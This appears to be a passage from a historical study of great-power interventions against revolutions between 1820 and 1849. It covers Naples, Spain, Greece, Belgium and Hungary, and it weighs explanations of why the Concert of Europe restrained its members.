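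By this standard a king could grant his subjects almost any constitution, as long as he did so freely. The passage also omits the Troppau Protocol's condition that a revolution had to endanger other states before the allies could act. A peaceful revolution in a remote country would be as void as a violent one next door, although the circular does not claim that the allies could always invade to reverse it.

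Stuart Wortley disliked the Neapolitan revolution, which he thought was the work of a faction. But he pointed out that the British had often won their liberties by force of arms and always against the will of the sovereign. Sir James Mackintosh objected that the allies made no distinction between a rebellion against a bloody tyranny and a mutiny against a mild government. The allies could hardly have made that distinction, because if a change is lawful only when the ruler wills it, how he has behaved does not matter.

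Castlereagh, by then Marquess of Londonderry, again rejected the idea that some states could act as a tribunal over the internal affairs of others. But he also told the House that a conspiracy threatened every regular government, and he would not say how far general principles like the allies' might be defensible against it. This position was much closer to that of the eastern powers than his December dispatch had been. The House voted 113 to 59 against requesting the documents.

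### Did Metternich mean it?

Šedivý argues that Metternich sincerely believed he needed Ferdinand's request and did not want it only for appearances. In this account, which builds on Wolfram Siemann's biography, Metternich took international law to consist of the treaties states had made. He held that it bound large and small states equally, and that the settlement of 1815 would lose its credibility if the great powers ignored it. He had no difficulty dealing with republics such as Switzerland and the United States, because he thought that a country's acknowledged government represented it, whatever its form. In his view, a revolutionary government did not represent its country until other states had formally recognised it.

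Metternich applied these views beyond Naples. When Austrian troops put down revolutions in central Italy in 1831, he considered the pope's consent essential before they entered the Papal States. In February 1832 French troops seized the papal port of Ancona by night, without an invitation, to counterbalance Austrian influence. Metternich called the occupation a clear violation of the law of nations. He also condemned two actions that had nothing to do with revolution: the French invasion of Algeria in 1830 and Britain's seizure of Neapolitan merchant ships in 1840, in a dispute over Sicilian sulphur.

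This is good evidence that Metternich held a consistent view, but weaker evidence that the view restrained him, because in each of these disputes another power had broken the law. Šedivý concedes that respect for treaties suited Austria. A better test would be a case where Austria wanted to intervene but held back because nobody had asked it to.

Naples in 1820 was not such an occasion. Metternich had threatened to go ahead alone well before Ferdinand asked for help in January 1821. In Metternich's defence, Wirtschafter records that Austria already claimed in October to have the Neapolitan government's support. Austria presumably meant the king's support, since the Neapolitan foreign minister was promising armed resistance at the time. This is consistent with Metternich taking the requirement seriously but being confident of meeting it, because a frightened king was unlikely to refuse.

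Metternich did not always insist on a request. In 1840, during a war scare with France, he proposed a league to prevent wars between European states rather than to suppress revolutions. Its fifth article allowed the great powers to act when the general peace was in danger, even if no state had asked for help.

### The Treaty of Berlin

Metternich got a text closer to his own views in the treaty that Austria, Prussia and Russia signed in Berlin on 15 October 1833. The treaty was a response to the doctrine of non-intervention that the new French government had announced after the revolution of 1830. France applied the doctrine rather aggressively, warning Turin that if an Austrian army entered another Italian state, French troops would cross Piedmont to oppose it, with or without the king's permission.

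Under this treaty, as Šedivý summarises it, any independent state may ask another for military help against an internal or external threat. The state asked may agree or refuse, and no other power has a right to object. If anyone tries to obstruct help given by one of the three signatories, all three will treat it as a hostile act against themselves.

| | Troppau Protocol, 1820 | Treaty of Berlin, 1833 |
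|---|---|---|
| What permits intervention | A revolution that endangers neighbouring states | A request from a legitimate government |
| Who judges the danger | The allies | The ruler who asks and the state that agrees to help |
| Whether the ruler can prevent it | The text does not require his consent | Yes, by not asking |
| What other powers may do | Join the allied action or stand aside | Stand aside, or face all three signatories |

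Metternich thought the new treaty rested on "the least contestable rules of the law of nations". It was more modest than the protocol, because the three powers no longer claimed the right to expel a state from the European alliance, to force it back in, or to act without its ruler's consent.

But the treaty of 1833 barely defined a threat. A ruler could ask for troops against any internal danger, even one that affected nobody outside the country, whereas the protocol had at least required a risk to the neighbours. The treaty therefore covered far more kinds of trouble, though fewer governments, since it applied only to those that asked. It was also open to Castlereagh's earlier objection that foreign armies would support established power however badly rulers abused it.

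### Whose consent counts

The consent rule depends on the request being genuine, and Ferdinand made two contradictory declarations within six months. The allies dismissed the first, his oath of July 1820, as forced. But Nunziante's appeal can be read as honest advice from a general who knew his troops, and Stuart Wortley noted that the new system had run quietly for several months with the king's sanction. Kings have seldom given up power without some fear of what would happen if they kept it. If such fear always made a concession void, no king could make a binding settlement with his people in a crisis, and they would have little reason to lay down their arms in return for one.

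Ferdinand's request at Laibach is hard to defend under the same test. The allies needed to show that he had sworn his oath under duress but made the request freely. Yet he made it on Austrian soil, as the guest of monarchs who had already announced that they would get their way by mediation or by force. In March 1821, according to Hansard, one MP remarked drily that he would not claim Ferdinand had rejoiced at the chance to break his oath, and left it to the allies to cast "such a foul imputation" on a fellow monarch.

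Ferdinand probably wanted the Austrians to come, but his request is poor evidence of that, because Austria would almost certainly have marched even if he had refused. A fair rule would judge both declarations by whether he could have said no and what would have happened to him if he had.

Even if Ferdinand had been entirely free, he might not have had the authority to ask for intervention. Under the constitution, he shared power with a parliament, and he was inviting a foreign army to abolish it. A ruler who shares power may invite foreign help for some purposes, but not to remove the body he shares it with. The allies could reply that the constitution was void, so Ferdinand still held sole power. That may be right, but the king and the parliament disagreed on this very point, and his request could not settle it.

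Metternich held that only a recognized government could speak for a state. The allies had refused to recognize the constitutional government in Naples, so the powers that wanted to intervene also decided who was entitled to invite them. This is the greatest weakness of the rule that a ruler's request can justify intervention. It applies less to Charles Felix's request, because he had not sworn to uphold the constitution, but he too was asking foreigners to overrule a regent who had accepted it in his absence.

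The rule did impose some limits. Under it, the French were wrong to occupy Ancona, and a revolution that the ruler accepted and continued to support would be protected. If Ferdinand had stayed in Naples and kept his oath, Austria would have had to rely on the 1815 treaty, the Troppau doctrine or a claim of self-defence, all of which were easier to dispute. That helps explain why the allies wanted him out of the country before the invasion.

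A ruler's consent restrains a foreign army much less after it arrives, because a king who owes his throne to foreign troops is in no position to send them home. The allies had planned to stay in Naples for three years, but the Austrians stayed for six.

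## Intervention by one power with allied backing in Spain, 1823

Ferdinand VII of Spain could not openly invite a foreign army, as his uncle, the king of Naples, had done at Laibach, because he was still in Madrid among the politicians and soldiers who had made him accept the constitution. France invaded anyway in April 1823, with the backing of the eastern powers. Five months earlier, those powers had listed the events that would oblige them to help France in a war with Spain, but none of them had happened by the time France invaded.

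### Why the allies left Spain alone in 1820

In 1820 the eastern powers disapproved of the Spanish revolution but kept their envoys in Madrid. Wirtschafter finds that Austria feared revolt might engulf Spain and its colonies, but told Russia in April that the allies had no responsibility to act because the king had not asked for advice or help. Britain would consider joint action only if the royal family or Portugal seemed to be in danger. Even Sturdza, who thought liberalism in Spain had reached the height of absurdity, did not accept that a revolution in itself justified intervention.

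Alexander hoped the Cortes, the Spanish parliament, would itself repudiate the revolution. In a memorandum of 1 May 1820, his government suggested that the Cortes condemn the mutiny, pledge obedience to the king and restore order. The allies could then declare the revolution over and stay on friendly terms with Spain. This was wishful thinking, because the Cortes owed its power to the mutiny, but it would have let the allies accept a Spanish parliament. That summer Bulgari, the Russian chargé d'affaires, reported that the deputies' discussions were moderate.

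The intervention in Naples made one in Spain look feasible. Kapodistrias wrote from Laibach that success in Naples might lead to the same result in Spain, and Alexander was willing as long as France took part and Britain did not object. The Spanish government and the allies both had more reason for fear than in 1820. Politicians in Madrid also thought an intervention feasible, and some told the Cortes that Spain would be next. Even before the Austrians marched on Naples, the Spanish government had come under pressure at home to support revolts abroad, and the allies heard that its diplomats were involved in the revolutions in Italy and Portugal.

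In July 1822 the failed revolt of the royal guards brought radicals to power, and the allies came to see Ferdinand as a prisoner. His captivity served to justify intervention, as the royal invitation had in Naples. Austria argued in a proposal of 31 October that this captivity gave the allies a new right to decide their future relations with Spain. According to erc-secure-db's *Congress of Verona (1822)*, a summary from Utrecht University, the eastern powers had earlier refused a request for help from Ferdinand. They were now prepared to act without a public request.

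### The Congress of Verona

Wellington, who went to the congress in Castlereagh's place, expected to deal mainly with Russia's quarrel with Turkey. In Paris, on the way, he learned that Spain would be a major subject, and he asked for instructions. Canning, the new foreign secretary, replied on 27 September 1822 that Britain would not be a party to interference by force or menace, "come what may". The congress opened on 20 October.

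Alexander offered to send 150,000 Russian soldiers towards Spain by way of Germany and Piedmont, the kind of march Castlereagh had feared in 1818. Wellington, Metternich and the French foreign minister, Mathieu de Montmorency, opposed the offer for different reasons. Metternich did not want a Russian army crossing Germany, and Montmorency wanted any war in Spain to be a French one.

Montmorency asked the allies whether they would break off relations with Spain if France did, what moral support they would give France to frighten revolutionaries everywhere if war followed, and how much material help they would provide if France asked for it. The British prime minister, Lord Liverpool, later read these three questions to the House of Lords (Hansard, *HL Deb 14 April 1823 vol 8 cc839-72*). The second question shows that France wanted the alliance's public backing at least as much as its troops.

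The eastern powers agreed to support France, but then had to define the kind of war they would support. On 19 November they and France signed minutes that listed the events obliging them to act together. Wirtschafter summarises the list from the Russian records:

1. Spain attacks French territory, or its government directly provokes rebellion among the subjects of one of the powers.
2. The Spaniards declare the king deposed, or start legal proceedings against him or his family.
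3. The Spanish government formally restricts the royal family's rights of succession.

A second article let any signatory propose further cases, which the allies would consider together. Liverpool gave the Lords a slightly different list, in which spreading revolutionary opinions counted only if Spain did it "by force of arms", while any violence towards the royal family counted. Britain had not signed the minutes, so Wirtschafter's version is probably more reliable.

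This was a much better definition of a threat than the one in the Troppau Protocol. It covered a single country and particular acts, and neither the revolution nor the constitution of 1812 was enough by itself to justify action. It also had some connection with the alliance's original purpose. An unsigned memorandum of 15 November, in the congress papers, describes the French government as worryingly weak and another revolution in France as a danger to Europe. If events in Spain could set off a revolution in France, acting against Spain extended the alliance's reach without changing its purpose. That argument is stronger for Spain, which borders France, than for Naples. But it hardly explains why the allies should fight over the succession to the Spanish throne.

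Wellington refused to sign and gave his reasons in a note of 19 November, attached to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Sitzung vom 20. November 1822*. He wrote that the British government did not think the listed events probable, and that the list might endanger the people it was meant to protect. Foreign envoys in Madrid had twice spoken up for the king's safety. He thought such appeals useful when they were spontaneous, but believed that organised interference from abroad would weaken the king's supporters, in Spain more than elsewhere. He also pointed out that the list offered Ferdinand's relatives a protection that other countries' laws did not give their own royal families.

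The eastern powers also planned to send critical dispatches to Madrid. In his statement of 20 November, *Stellungnahme Wellingtons*, Wellington predicted that these would irritate the Spanish government, embarrass the French one and probably end in a diplomatic break. Britain would not comment on another state's internal affairs unless they affected "the essential interests of His Majesty's subjects". Castlereagh had allowed the same loose exception in 1821.

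On the same day the five powers decided not to draw up a general protocol on Spain and agreed to treat the papers they had exchanged as simple communications between cabinets. Newspapers later printed a supposed secret treaty of Verona, dated 22 November 1822, in which the powers promised to destroy representative government throughout Europe. The historian T. R. Schellenberg identified it in 1935 as a newspaper forgery.

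### From a conditional promise to a war

The eastern powers had promised to help France in certain events and to put diplomatic pressure on Spain, which fell well short of a mandate to invade. Reference works nevertheless often treat the invasion as the decision of the Congress of Verona. The Columbia Electronic Encyclopedia's *Verona, Congress of* has the French army acting "under mandate of the Holy Alliance". François-René de Chateaubriand, a French delegate at Verona who became foreign minister when Montmorency resigned soon afterwards, maintains in *Congrés de Vérone* that the congress did not push France into war and that Prussia and especially Austria strongly opposed one. He was proud of the war and had a motive to play down everyone else's part in it, but the documents support him on this point.

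The congress's dispatches led to the break that Wellington had predicted, so Chateaubriand goes too far when he dismisses its intervention as three insignificant dispatches. Bulgari, the Russian envoy, was to read his dispatch to the Spanish foreign minister, give him a copy, and campaign against the government among officials and in society. If he received no satisfactory answer within fifteen days, he was to ask for his passports. The Russian government did not expect the Spaniards to listen. The French prime minister, Joseph de Villèle, who according to Chateaubriand did not want the war, asked the allies to hold the dispatches back, but they refused. The three eastern envoys left Madrid in January 1823.

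France had declined Britain's offer to mediate. Canning told the Commons, in a speech recorded in Hansard, that the French complained of the effect of Spanish events on tranquillity in France and said they had no distinct grievance that Spain could put right. This left Spain with nothing to offer. Britain had just settled its own quarrel with Spain, over pirates and captured merchant ships, because it could specify its losses. Spain set aside about half a million pounds to pay the claims.

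Wellington also sent his friend Lord Fitzroy Somerset to Madrid in January to suggest changes to the constitution. Canning insisted that this was friendly advice and that nothing depended on the Spaniards accepting it. They did not, and on 28 January Louis XVIII told the French chambers that 100,000 men were ready to march. He also appeared to say that a people could receive its institutions only from its king. Canning replied that such a principle struck "directly at the root of the British constitution", and the French government then denied having meant it.

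Two days after the speech, the French foreign ministry was still describing the army at the Pyrenees as defensive. In a letter printed in Hansard's *HC Deb 21 April 1823 vol 8 cc1142-4*, it reassured Portugal that the troops were there in case Spain menaced "our territory or our institutions". The mention of institutions meant that Spain could count as a threat just by keeping its own constitution, even if it took no military action.

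### Whether any listed event had occurred

Liverpool told the Lords that none of the listed events had happened by the end of the congress and that none had seemed likely. Canning told the Commons that none had happened by January either. Both men were defending British policy, but France's conduct supports their account, since France never asked the eastern powers for the help it could have claimed if one of the events had happened.

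A few events might have met the listed conditions. Liverpool conceded that incidents, perhaps without the Spanish government's connivance, had given France a plausible reason to keep some troops at the border. The eastern powers accused the Spanish revolutionaries of trying to stir up revolt in France. That might have met the first condition in Wirtschafter's version, but they used the accusation to justify recalling their envoys and did not invoke the list. In February 1823 a crowd broke into the royal palace in Madrid after Ferdinand dismissed his ministers, and he took them back. But he was neither deposed nor tried, and Louis had already announced that his army was ready.

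Even so, France did not break the agreement. The list fixed when the eastern powers had to help France, but it did not restrict when France, the only country likely to fight, could act alone. France also did not have to use the second article, which would have required it to argue for a new case in front of its allies. An AI treaty would have the same gap if it listed the violations that obliged members to respond but did not forbid them to act on anything else.

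### France's own reasons

Louis XVIII and Ferdinand VII were both Bourbons, and Louis presented the war as a way to save the Spanish throne for their family. This worried the British, who had fought both countries in the eighteenth century, when the two Bourbon courts were allies. On 31 March, according to papers printed by the UK Parliament, Canning sent Paris an unpublished article from Britain's 1814 treaty with Spain, in which Spain had promised not to enter into another family pact with France.

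The French government was also unsure of its army's loyalty. The Carbonari had tried to incite several garrisons to revolt in 1821 and 1822, and in September 1822 the authorities guillotined four sergeants from a regiment stationed at La Rochelle. A short, successful war might win the soldiers over to the dynasty, but they might also mutiny at the frontier.

Prestige was also a motive. Chateaubriand wanted France to act as a great power again, and later boasted that it had done in six months what Napoleon could not do in seven years. Allied backing was also useful to him because, he writes, Russia's note at Verona gave France support against Britain. If Britain objected to the invasion, it would probably have to object alone.

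The French troops in the Pyrenees were first posted there as a quarantine line against an epidemic of yellow fever in Barcelona in 1821. On 5 June 1822, as Canning reminded the Commons, Louis XVIII declared that they had kept the contagion out, that he was keeping them there for the same purpose, and that only malice could find any other. By the autumn the government was calling them an army of observation, and the following spring it used them to invade Spain. Diplomats had been comparing revolution to a plague for years, and France's use of a real quarantine force against a revolution is a clear case of widened purpose.

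### From the Bidasoa to Cádiz

On 6 April 1823 a small band of French and Italian exiles stood with the revolutionary tricolour flag on the Spanish side of the Bidasoa, the border river, and called on the French soldiers to join them. French artillery fired on them, which showed that the army was loyal, and the invasion began the next day. About 100,000 men crossed into Spain under the Duke of Angoulême, the king's nephew and the brother of the murdered Duke of Berry.

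The Spaniards had fought Napoleon's troops for six years, but there was no national rising against the French in 1823. The French paid for their supplies in cash, and Spanish royalists fought beside them. Liverpool had told the Lords that Spain was already in a civil war of the countryside against the towns, and that France could not succeed unless most Spaniards helped it. Several constitutional generals stopped fighting or changed sides. Angoulême entered Madrid on 24 May.

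By then the Spanish government had retreated to Seville, taking the king. When Ferdinand refused to move on to Cádiz in June, the Cortes declared him temporarily unfit to rule, appointed a regency and took him there anyway. It restored his powers four days later. The suspension came closer than any earlier event to the second event on the Verona list, though it fell short of deposition. Wellington had warned that outside interference would endanger the royal family, and it was the invasion that led the Cortes to suspend the king.

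On the night of 30 August the French attacked the Trocadero, a fortified position across the bay from Cádiz, and captured it the next day. They bombarded the city in September. The Cortes gave up at the end of the month, and on 1 October Ferdinand crossed the bay to the French.

### The king the French restored

Ferdinand had granted an amnesty in September. Once free, he withdrew it, declared that he had in effect been a prisoner since 1820, and annulled the constitution and every law passed under it. On 7 November the authorities in Madrid hanged Riego, whose mutiny had started the revolution.

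Angoulême had already tried to restrain the royalists. The French had installed a regency in Madrid, and its supporters were filling the prisons with liberals. On 8 August, at Andújar in Andalusia, Angoulême forbade the Spanish authorities to arrest anyone without a French commander's permission and ordered the release of political prisoners. The regency protested and royalist volunteers were furious. Within three weeks the French had narrowed the order so far that it protected little more than soldiers who had surrendered on agreed terms. Angoulême commanded the strongest army in Spain, but the royalists knew he could not use it against them because he had come to rescue them.

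The allies had made this outcome more likely by not agreeing beforehand on what should replace the constitution. For Naples they had at least approved an outline of the new government, weak as it was. For Spain, Russia rejected the constitution of 1812 in its instructions to Bulgari and called for restoring the king's authority, but did not insist on any particular form of government. France therefore had no allied plan to hold Ferdinand to, and the eastern powers had no army in Spain to impose one.

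The occupation lasted much longer than the war. The erc-secure-db summary dates the expeditionary force's departure to November 1823, but only part of it can have left then. Under an agreement of February 1824, 45,000 French troops were to stay until July, and the two governments then extended the term. Wirtschafter dates their departure to 1827, but the last garrison, in Cádiz, did not leave until 1828. Villèle had asked the French chambers for an extra 100 million francs for the war, but the war cost about twice that. Ferdinand became somewhat milder after 1824, enough that some extreme royalists in Catalonia rebelled against him in 1827.

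### The limits Britain set

Canning protested against the war but kept Britain neutral. In a dispatch to Paris, part of which he read to the Commons on 14 April, he named three French actions that might bring the two countries into conflict: a permanent military occupation of Spain, an attack on Portugal, and any attempt to acquire Spain's former American colonies by conquest or cession. He worded this politely, saying that French assurances allowed him to rule out all three.

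Liverpool's reasons for neutrality were mostly practical. He reckoned that a war in Spain cost four times as much as one in most other European countries. He also argued that Britain would be helping one half of the Spanish people against the other, and that the war, unpopular in France, would become popular there once it was against the English. Some critics thought that a threat of war might have stopped France. Liverpool answered that a government should not make a threat unless it was ready to carry it out. Earl Grey, for the opposition, replied that the government had failed largely because it had not kept to a direct and manly policy.

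The limit on occupation proved weak. Canning had ruled out only a permanent occupation, so French troops could stay for five years. The limit on Portugal was firmer. Britain had an old defensive alliance with Portugal, and Canning told the Commons that it required Britain to fight if France attacked Portugal, but not if Portugal chose to join the war on Spain's side. France left Portugal alone. In December 1826, when Portuguese rebels who had armed themselves in Spain crossed the border, Canning decided that the alliance applied and sent British troops to Lisbon.

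## Where the doctrine was not applied, and what explains its limits

The Troppau doctrine alone cannot explain when the eastern powers intervened, because they applied it unevenly. By 1823 most of Spain's American colonies had rebelled and become republics. Under the doctrine, this should have worried the eastern powers more than the revolution in Naples did, since the colonies had thrown off their king altogether. But the allies sent no army across the Atlantic. Over the next thirty years the eastern powers also accepted successful revolutions in Greece, France and Belgium, while Russia helped to crush one in Hungary.

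### Spanish America

In August 1823, while French troops were besieging Cádiz, Canning asked Richard Rush, the American minister in London, whether the United States would join Britain in opposing any allied attack on Spain's former colonies. President James Monroe sent the papers to former president Thomas Jefferson. In his covering letter, *James Monroe to Thomas Jefferson October 17 1823*, he explained that Canning wanted only a statement of opinion but expected it to defeat the allies' plans. Monroe asked whether the United States should entangle itself in European politics and wars at all.

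Canning had not waited for an answer. In talks that began on 9 October, the French ambassador, the Prince de Polignac, assured him that France "abjured, in any case, any design of acting against the colonies by force of ...", according to the record printed in the UK Parliament's *Communications with France and Spain*. Polignac would not say what settlement France favoured until the king of Spain was free, but promised to discuss one with the allies, including Britain. France probably gave up little by renouncing force. It had toyed for years with putting Bourbon princes on American thrones, but there is little sign that it was preparing an expedition, which the British navy could have stopped anyway. When Ferdinand VII invited the powers to a conference on the colonies that December, Canning refused to attend. Britain recognised Mexico, Colombia and Buenos Aires about a year later.

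In his message to Congress of 2 December 1823, the origin of the Monroe Doctrine, Monroe warned the allied powers that the United States would regard any attempt to "extend their system to any portion of this hemisphere" as dangerous (Teaching American History, *Annual Message to Congress (1823)*). Like the eastern powers, he treated the spread of a foreign political system as a threat in itself. He also argued that Spain was too weak and too far away to subdue the new governments. His warning cannot have stopped a French expedition, since Polignac had renounced one about seven weeks earlier. The United States also had only a small navy with which to enforce the warning. Monroe did not extend the same support to rebels in Europe. According to the introduction to another edition, *Monroe Doctrine*, Secretary of State John Quincy Adams persuaded him not to recognise revolutionary Greece.

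### Greece

The Greek revolt fitted the eastern powers' idea of a revolution better than the Neapolitan one did. A secret society, the Hetairia, started it in February 1821 in the Danubian principalities, Ottoman provinces in what is now Romania. It reached the Peloponnese in March, while the allies were meeting at Laibach. Couderc, in *Du « Concert européen » au concert mondial, 1815-2015* (2015), finds that the Greeks modelled their constitutions of 1822 and 1823 directly on those of revolutionary France and translated parts of the French texts. The monarchs at Laibach condemned the revolt, and the next year the allies refused to receive a Greek delegation at Verona.

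But they did not send the sultan any troops. It would have been awkward for rulers who had sworn to follow Christian precepts to help a Muslim put down Christians, and the sultan had never joined their alliance. Metternich thought this should not affect the sultan's rights. When Britain, France and Russia later took up the Greek cause, he asked, in a passage Šedivý quotes, what Britain or Russia would say if France and Austria agreed to deprive them of a rebellious Ireland or Finland.

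Alexander had good reasons to fight for the Greeks. The Turks were massacring fellow Orthodox Christians, whom Russia claimed a treaty right to protect, and interfering with Russian ships. He sent an ultimatum and prepared for war, but held back. *Defensive realism and the Concert of Europe* (Rendall 2006) cites an internal Russian report of early 1826 that gives his reasons. He feared damaging his relations with the other powers and weakening the general peace, he did not want to help revolutionaries, and he hoped the allies would eventually cooperate. Alexander had pushed hardest for a general rule against revolution, and in this case his opposition to revolution helped restrain him from intervening.

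Alexander died in December 1825, and his brother Nicholas I was less patient. On 4 April 1826 Britain and Russia signed a protocol in St Petersburg offering to mediate between the sultan and the Greeks. Greece would govern itself but pay the sultan tribute, and neither power would seek territory or exclusive influence. According to Couderc, Canning wanted above all to stop Russia from acting alone and becoming the protector of Greece. France joined the plan in July 1827, partly to satisfy public enthusiasm for the Greeks. Austria and Prussia refused, and Metternich predicted that it would end in the triumph of a new revolution.

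On 20 October 1827, British, French and Russian fleets sent to impose an armistice destroyed an Ottoman and Egyptian fleet in the bay of Navarino. *Territory and Commitment* (Slantchev, 2005) attributes the battle to confusion, not a plan. Russia then won its own war against the Ottomans, and in 1830 the three powers recognised Greece as an independent state. By then Greece's head of government was Kapodistrias, the principal author of the Troppau Protocol, who had left Russian service over the Greek question.

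Couderc argues that in Greece the powers continued their earlier practice by combining the eastern powers' method of intervention with Britain's method of mediation. This describes their methods fairly, but the powers used them to help rebels against a sovereign, which the Troppau Protocol had been written to prevent.

### France and Belgium in 1830

In July 1830 Parisians overthrew Charles X, Louis XVIII's successor, and his cousin Louis-Philippe took the throne. The allies had a better legal case for acting here than in Naples or Spain, because France was the only country whose revolutions their treaties named. They recognised the new king instead. According to Slantchev, Louis-Philippe assured them that he would keep France's obligations and would not export unrest. Prussia was satisfied once he gave up any claim to the Rhineland. Wellington, now the British prime minister, saw no imminent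 danger. Nicholas broke off relations but later relented. Metternich tried and failed to organise opposition, and threatened war if France stirred up revolutions elsewhere, especially in Italy. The eastern powers were now waiting for France to act aggressively before intervening, much as Castlereagh had wanted them to do with Spain.

The Belgians, whom the peacemakers of 1815 had joined to the Dutch under King William I, rebelled in August and declared independence in October. They were challenging both a legitimate king and the map drawn at Vienna. Nicholas wanted to intervene and kept mobilising troops until late November, when a revolt broke out in Russian Poland. Many historians credit the Poles with stopping him, but Rendall thinks he could not have gone ahead anyway. The only practicable route that late in the year ran through Prussia. France had indicated that it would resist an intervention,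 and Prussia did not want to fight the French and the Belgians at once. Nicholas wrote that he would act alone if he had the chance, but Russia was telling the Dutch that it would move only with its allies' consent.

The five powers met in London, separated Belgium from the Netherlands and later guaranteed Belgian neutrality. When the Dutch attacked in August 1831, a French army drove them back, and the other powers accepted this on condition that the French then left. In a conference protocol quoted by Slantchev, the powers declared that treaties keep their force "whatever changes may take place in the internal organization of nations". Ten years after Troppau, the eastern powers had accepted that a state remained bound by its treaties whoever governed it.

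### Hungary in 1849

The revolutions of 1848 brought down Louis-Philippe in Paris and Metternich in Vienna. The eastern powers prepared for trouble from the new French republic but did not attack it. In April 1849 the Hungarian parliament deposed the Habsburgs, and Emperor Francis Joseph of Austria asked Tsar Nicholas I for help. Nicholas sent nearly 200,000 men. The Hungarians surrendered in August, and the Russian troops withdrew.

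Russia's intervention in Hungary fitted the Treaty of Berlin of 1833, which required only a request from a legitimate government. Tsar Nicholas also had his own reason to intervene, because Polish exiles were serving in the Hungarian army and their success might set off another revolt in Poland. Lord Palmerston, the British foreign secretary, had some sympathy with the Hungarians but thought Europe needed a strong Austria, and he did not try to stop the Russians. The encyclopedia article *Concert of Europe* treats the expedition as the best example of a great power declining to profit from a neighbour's revolution.

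### Four explanations

| Revolution | Whose interests were at stake | Who acted | With whose approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naples and Piedmont, 1820–21 | Austria's | Austria, for the kings | Russia and Prussia; Britain stood aside |
| Spain, 1820–23 | France's | France, for the king | The eastern powers; Britain protested but stayed neutral |
| Spanish America, to 1825 | Spain's and Britain's | No power helped Spain reconquer it | Britain and the United States opposed any intervention |
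| Greece, 1821–30 | Russia's, Austria's and Britain's | Britain, France and Russia, for the rebels, from 1826 | Austria and Prussia refused to take part |
| France, 1830 | Every great power's | Nobody | All the powers recognised the new king |
| Belgium, 1830–32 | France's, Prussia's and Britain's | France, with British naval help in 1832, against the Dutch king | All five powers approved the separation; the eastern powers used no force |
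| Hungary, 1848–49 | Austria's and Russia's | Russia, for the emperor | Austria asked for help; Britain and France stood aside |

Belief in their doctrine influenced what the eastern powers did. It helped to keep Alexander from supporting the Greeks, and it made Nicholas slow to accept Louis-Philippe. But it doesn't fully explain where they applied the doctrine. If they had applied it whenever they could, they would at least have tried to help the sultan and to restore Charles X.

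Each power's own interests explain much more. Austria acted in Italy, France in Spain and Russia in Hungary, all close to their own territory. Britain protected its trade with Spanish America. The clearest exception is Alexander's restraint in 1821, when war offered Russia obvious gains. This explanation is also suspect because it can fit opposite outcomes. If Nicholas had let Austria collapse in 1849, it would have been easy to say that a weak neighbour served Russia's interests.

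Shared fear of revolution among absolute monarchies explains why Austria, Prussia and Russia stayed together despite their rivalries, but not why constitutional France invaded Spain or why Nicholas joined Britain and France over Greece. This fear could also keep an army at home. Rendall finds that in 1830 the Prussian government expected a war to stir up radicals and wanted its troops available to keep order.

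The political scientist John Owen, in *The Clash of Ideas in World Politics* (2010), explains intervention by both fear and interest. He argues that rulers impose their own kind of government on other countries mostly when ideological conflict crosses borders, because a revolution abroad then threatens both their position at home and their influence over the country concerned. This describes Austria's position in Italy very well but Greece badly, since Russia stood to gain influence by supporting the rebels.

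The last explanation is that the powers lacked the physical means to intervene in some places. The eastern powers could not reach America against the British navy, and Nicholas could not reach Belgium without Prussia's cooperation. Naples, by contrast, was weak and within marching distance of Austrian Italy. But a lack of means cannot explain why Alexander did not fight the Turks in 1821, since he would probably have beaten them.

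Interests and means together account for nearly all the cases in the table. A great power usually intervened if it wanted to, if its forces could get there, and if no other great power was prepared to fight to stop it. Austria's interventions in central Italy in 1831, which are not in the table, also fit, because France objected loudly but gave way. But this rule doesn't predict which side a power would take, and it is easy to fit a rule to so few cases after the fact.

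### Did the Concert restrain its members?

Historians and political scientists disagree about whether the powers held back because of the Concert or simply because restraint suited them. Lindley, in *Avoiding Tragedy in Power Politics*, divides these scholars into optimists and pessimists. The leading optimist is Paul Schroeder, who argues that the peacemakers revolutionized diplomacy. Under the new rules, states consulted one another, acted moderately and considered how their actions would affect Europe as a whole. They could also restrain a partner by working with it inside the alliance, which Schroeder calls "grouping". Robert Jervis called the Concert the "best example of a security regime", a set of rules under which states hold back because they expect others to do the same.

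Korina Kagan looked for these rules in the powers' handling of the Ottoman Empire and found mostly ordinary power politics. She concludes, in a passage quoted by Lindley, that her findings "deprive institutionalism of its strongest case in the security area". Institutionalism is the view that shared rules and regular meetings change how states behave. The Greek affair supports her conclusion, since Britain and Russia negotiated the protocol of 1826 in secret from their allies, each partly to monitor the other.

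Slantchev attributes the peace to the settlement of 1815, not to any change in what states wanted. He argues that the settlement gave the strongest powers most of what they were after and arranged the map so that any attempt to change it would hurt other powers strong enough to resist. In Belgium, for example, France deterred Prussia, and the other four powers deterred France. Slantchev also argues that the general right of intervention claimed at Troppau never took hold, and that in practice each power could intervene in its own sphere of influence: Austria in Italy, France in Spain and Britain in Portugal.

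The division into spheres fits the table well, but Slantchev makes the interventions sound tidier than they were. He writes that Austria withdrew from Italy as soon as it had restored order, but its troops stayed in Naples for six years. He also writes that France followed its mandate from the allies exactly in Spain, but the allies never gave France a mandate to invade.

Jennifer Mitzen objects that this kind of explanation ignores what the statesmen thought they were doing. In a passage Lascurettes quotes, she points out that they added a promise to meet because they did not expect the new map to keep the peace by itself. Her book, *Power in Concert*, argues that governments find it harder to act inconsistently after giving their reasons in a shared forum, though she concedes that this does not always work. The Troppau doctrine is a difficult case for her argument, because three governments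 announced it to the whole of Europe and within six years one of them was negotiating on behalf of rebels.

Rendall tests for restraint by looking for gains that a power could have taken and did not. The best example is from 1829, when the Russian army was approaching Constantinople and neither Britain nor France was ready to stop it. Nesselrode later told Nicholas that a single word from him would have erased Turkey from among the governments of Europe. Nicholas preferred to keep a weak neighbour rather than risk a stronger one. His ministers also feared that the other powers would eventually combine against Russia.

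Rendall concludes that the balance of power restrained states that were already fairly easy to restrain. This seems right for Nicholas in 1829, where the evidence shows his caution but not that he was following a rule. Alexander's conduct in 1821 is better evidence for Schroeder and Jervis, since Rendall finds that loyalty to the alliance and opposition to revolution mattered to him at least as much as the risk that the West would oppose him.

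Lindley takes a middle position, arguing that the meetings helped because they let each power find out quickly what the others would fight for. At Troppau, for example, the eastern powers learned that Britain would reject their principle but would not defend Naples. Knowing this made coercion easier but war by miscalculation less likely.

### The interventions and the long peace

The great powers fought no war with one another from 1815 until 1854, when Britain and France joined the Ottoman Empire against Russia in the Crimean War. *The Concert of Europe* (Müller, 2019) attributes much of this peace to the Concert's norms, such as consulting in a crisis and taking no territory after an intervention.

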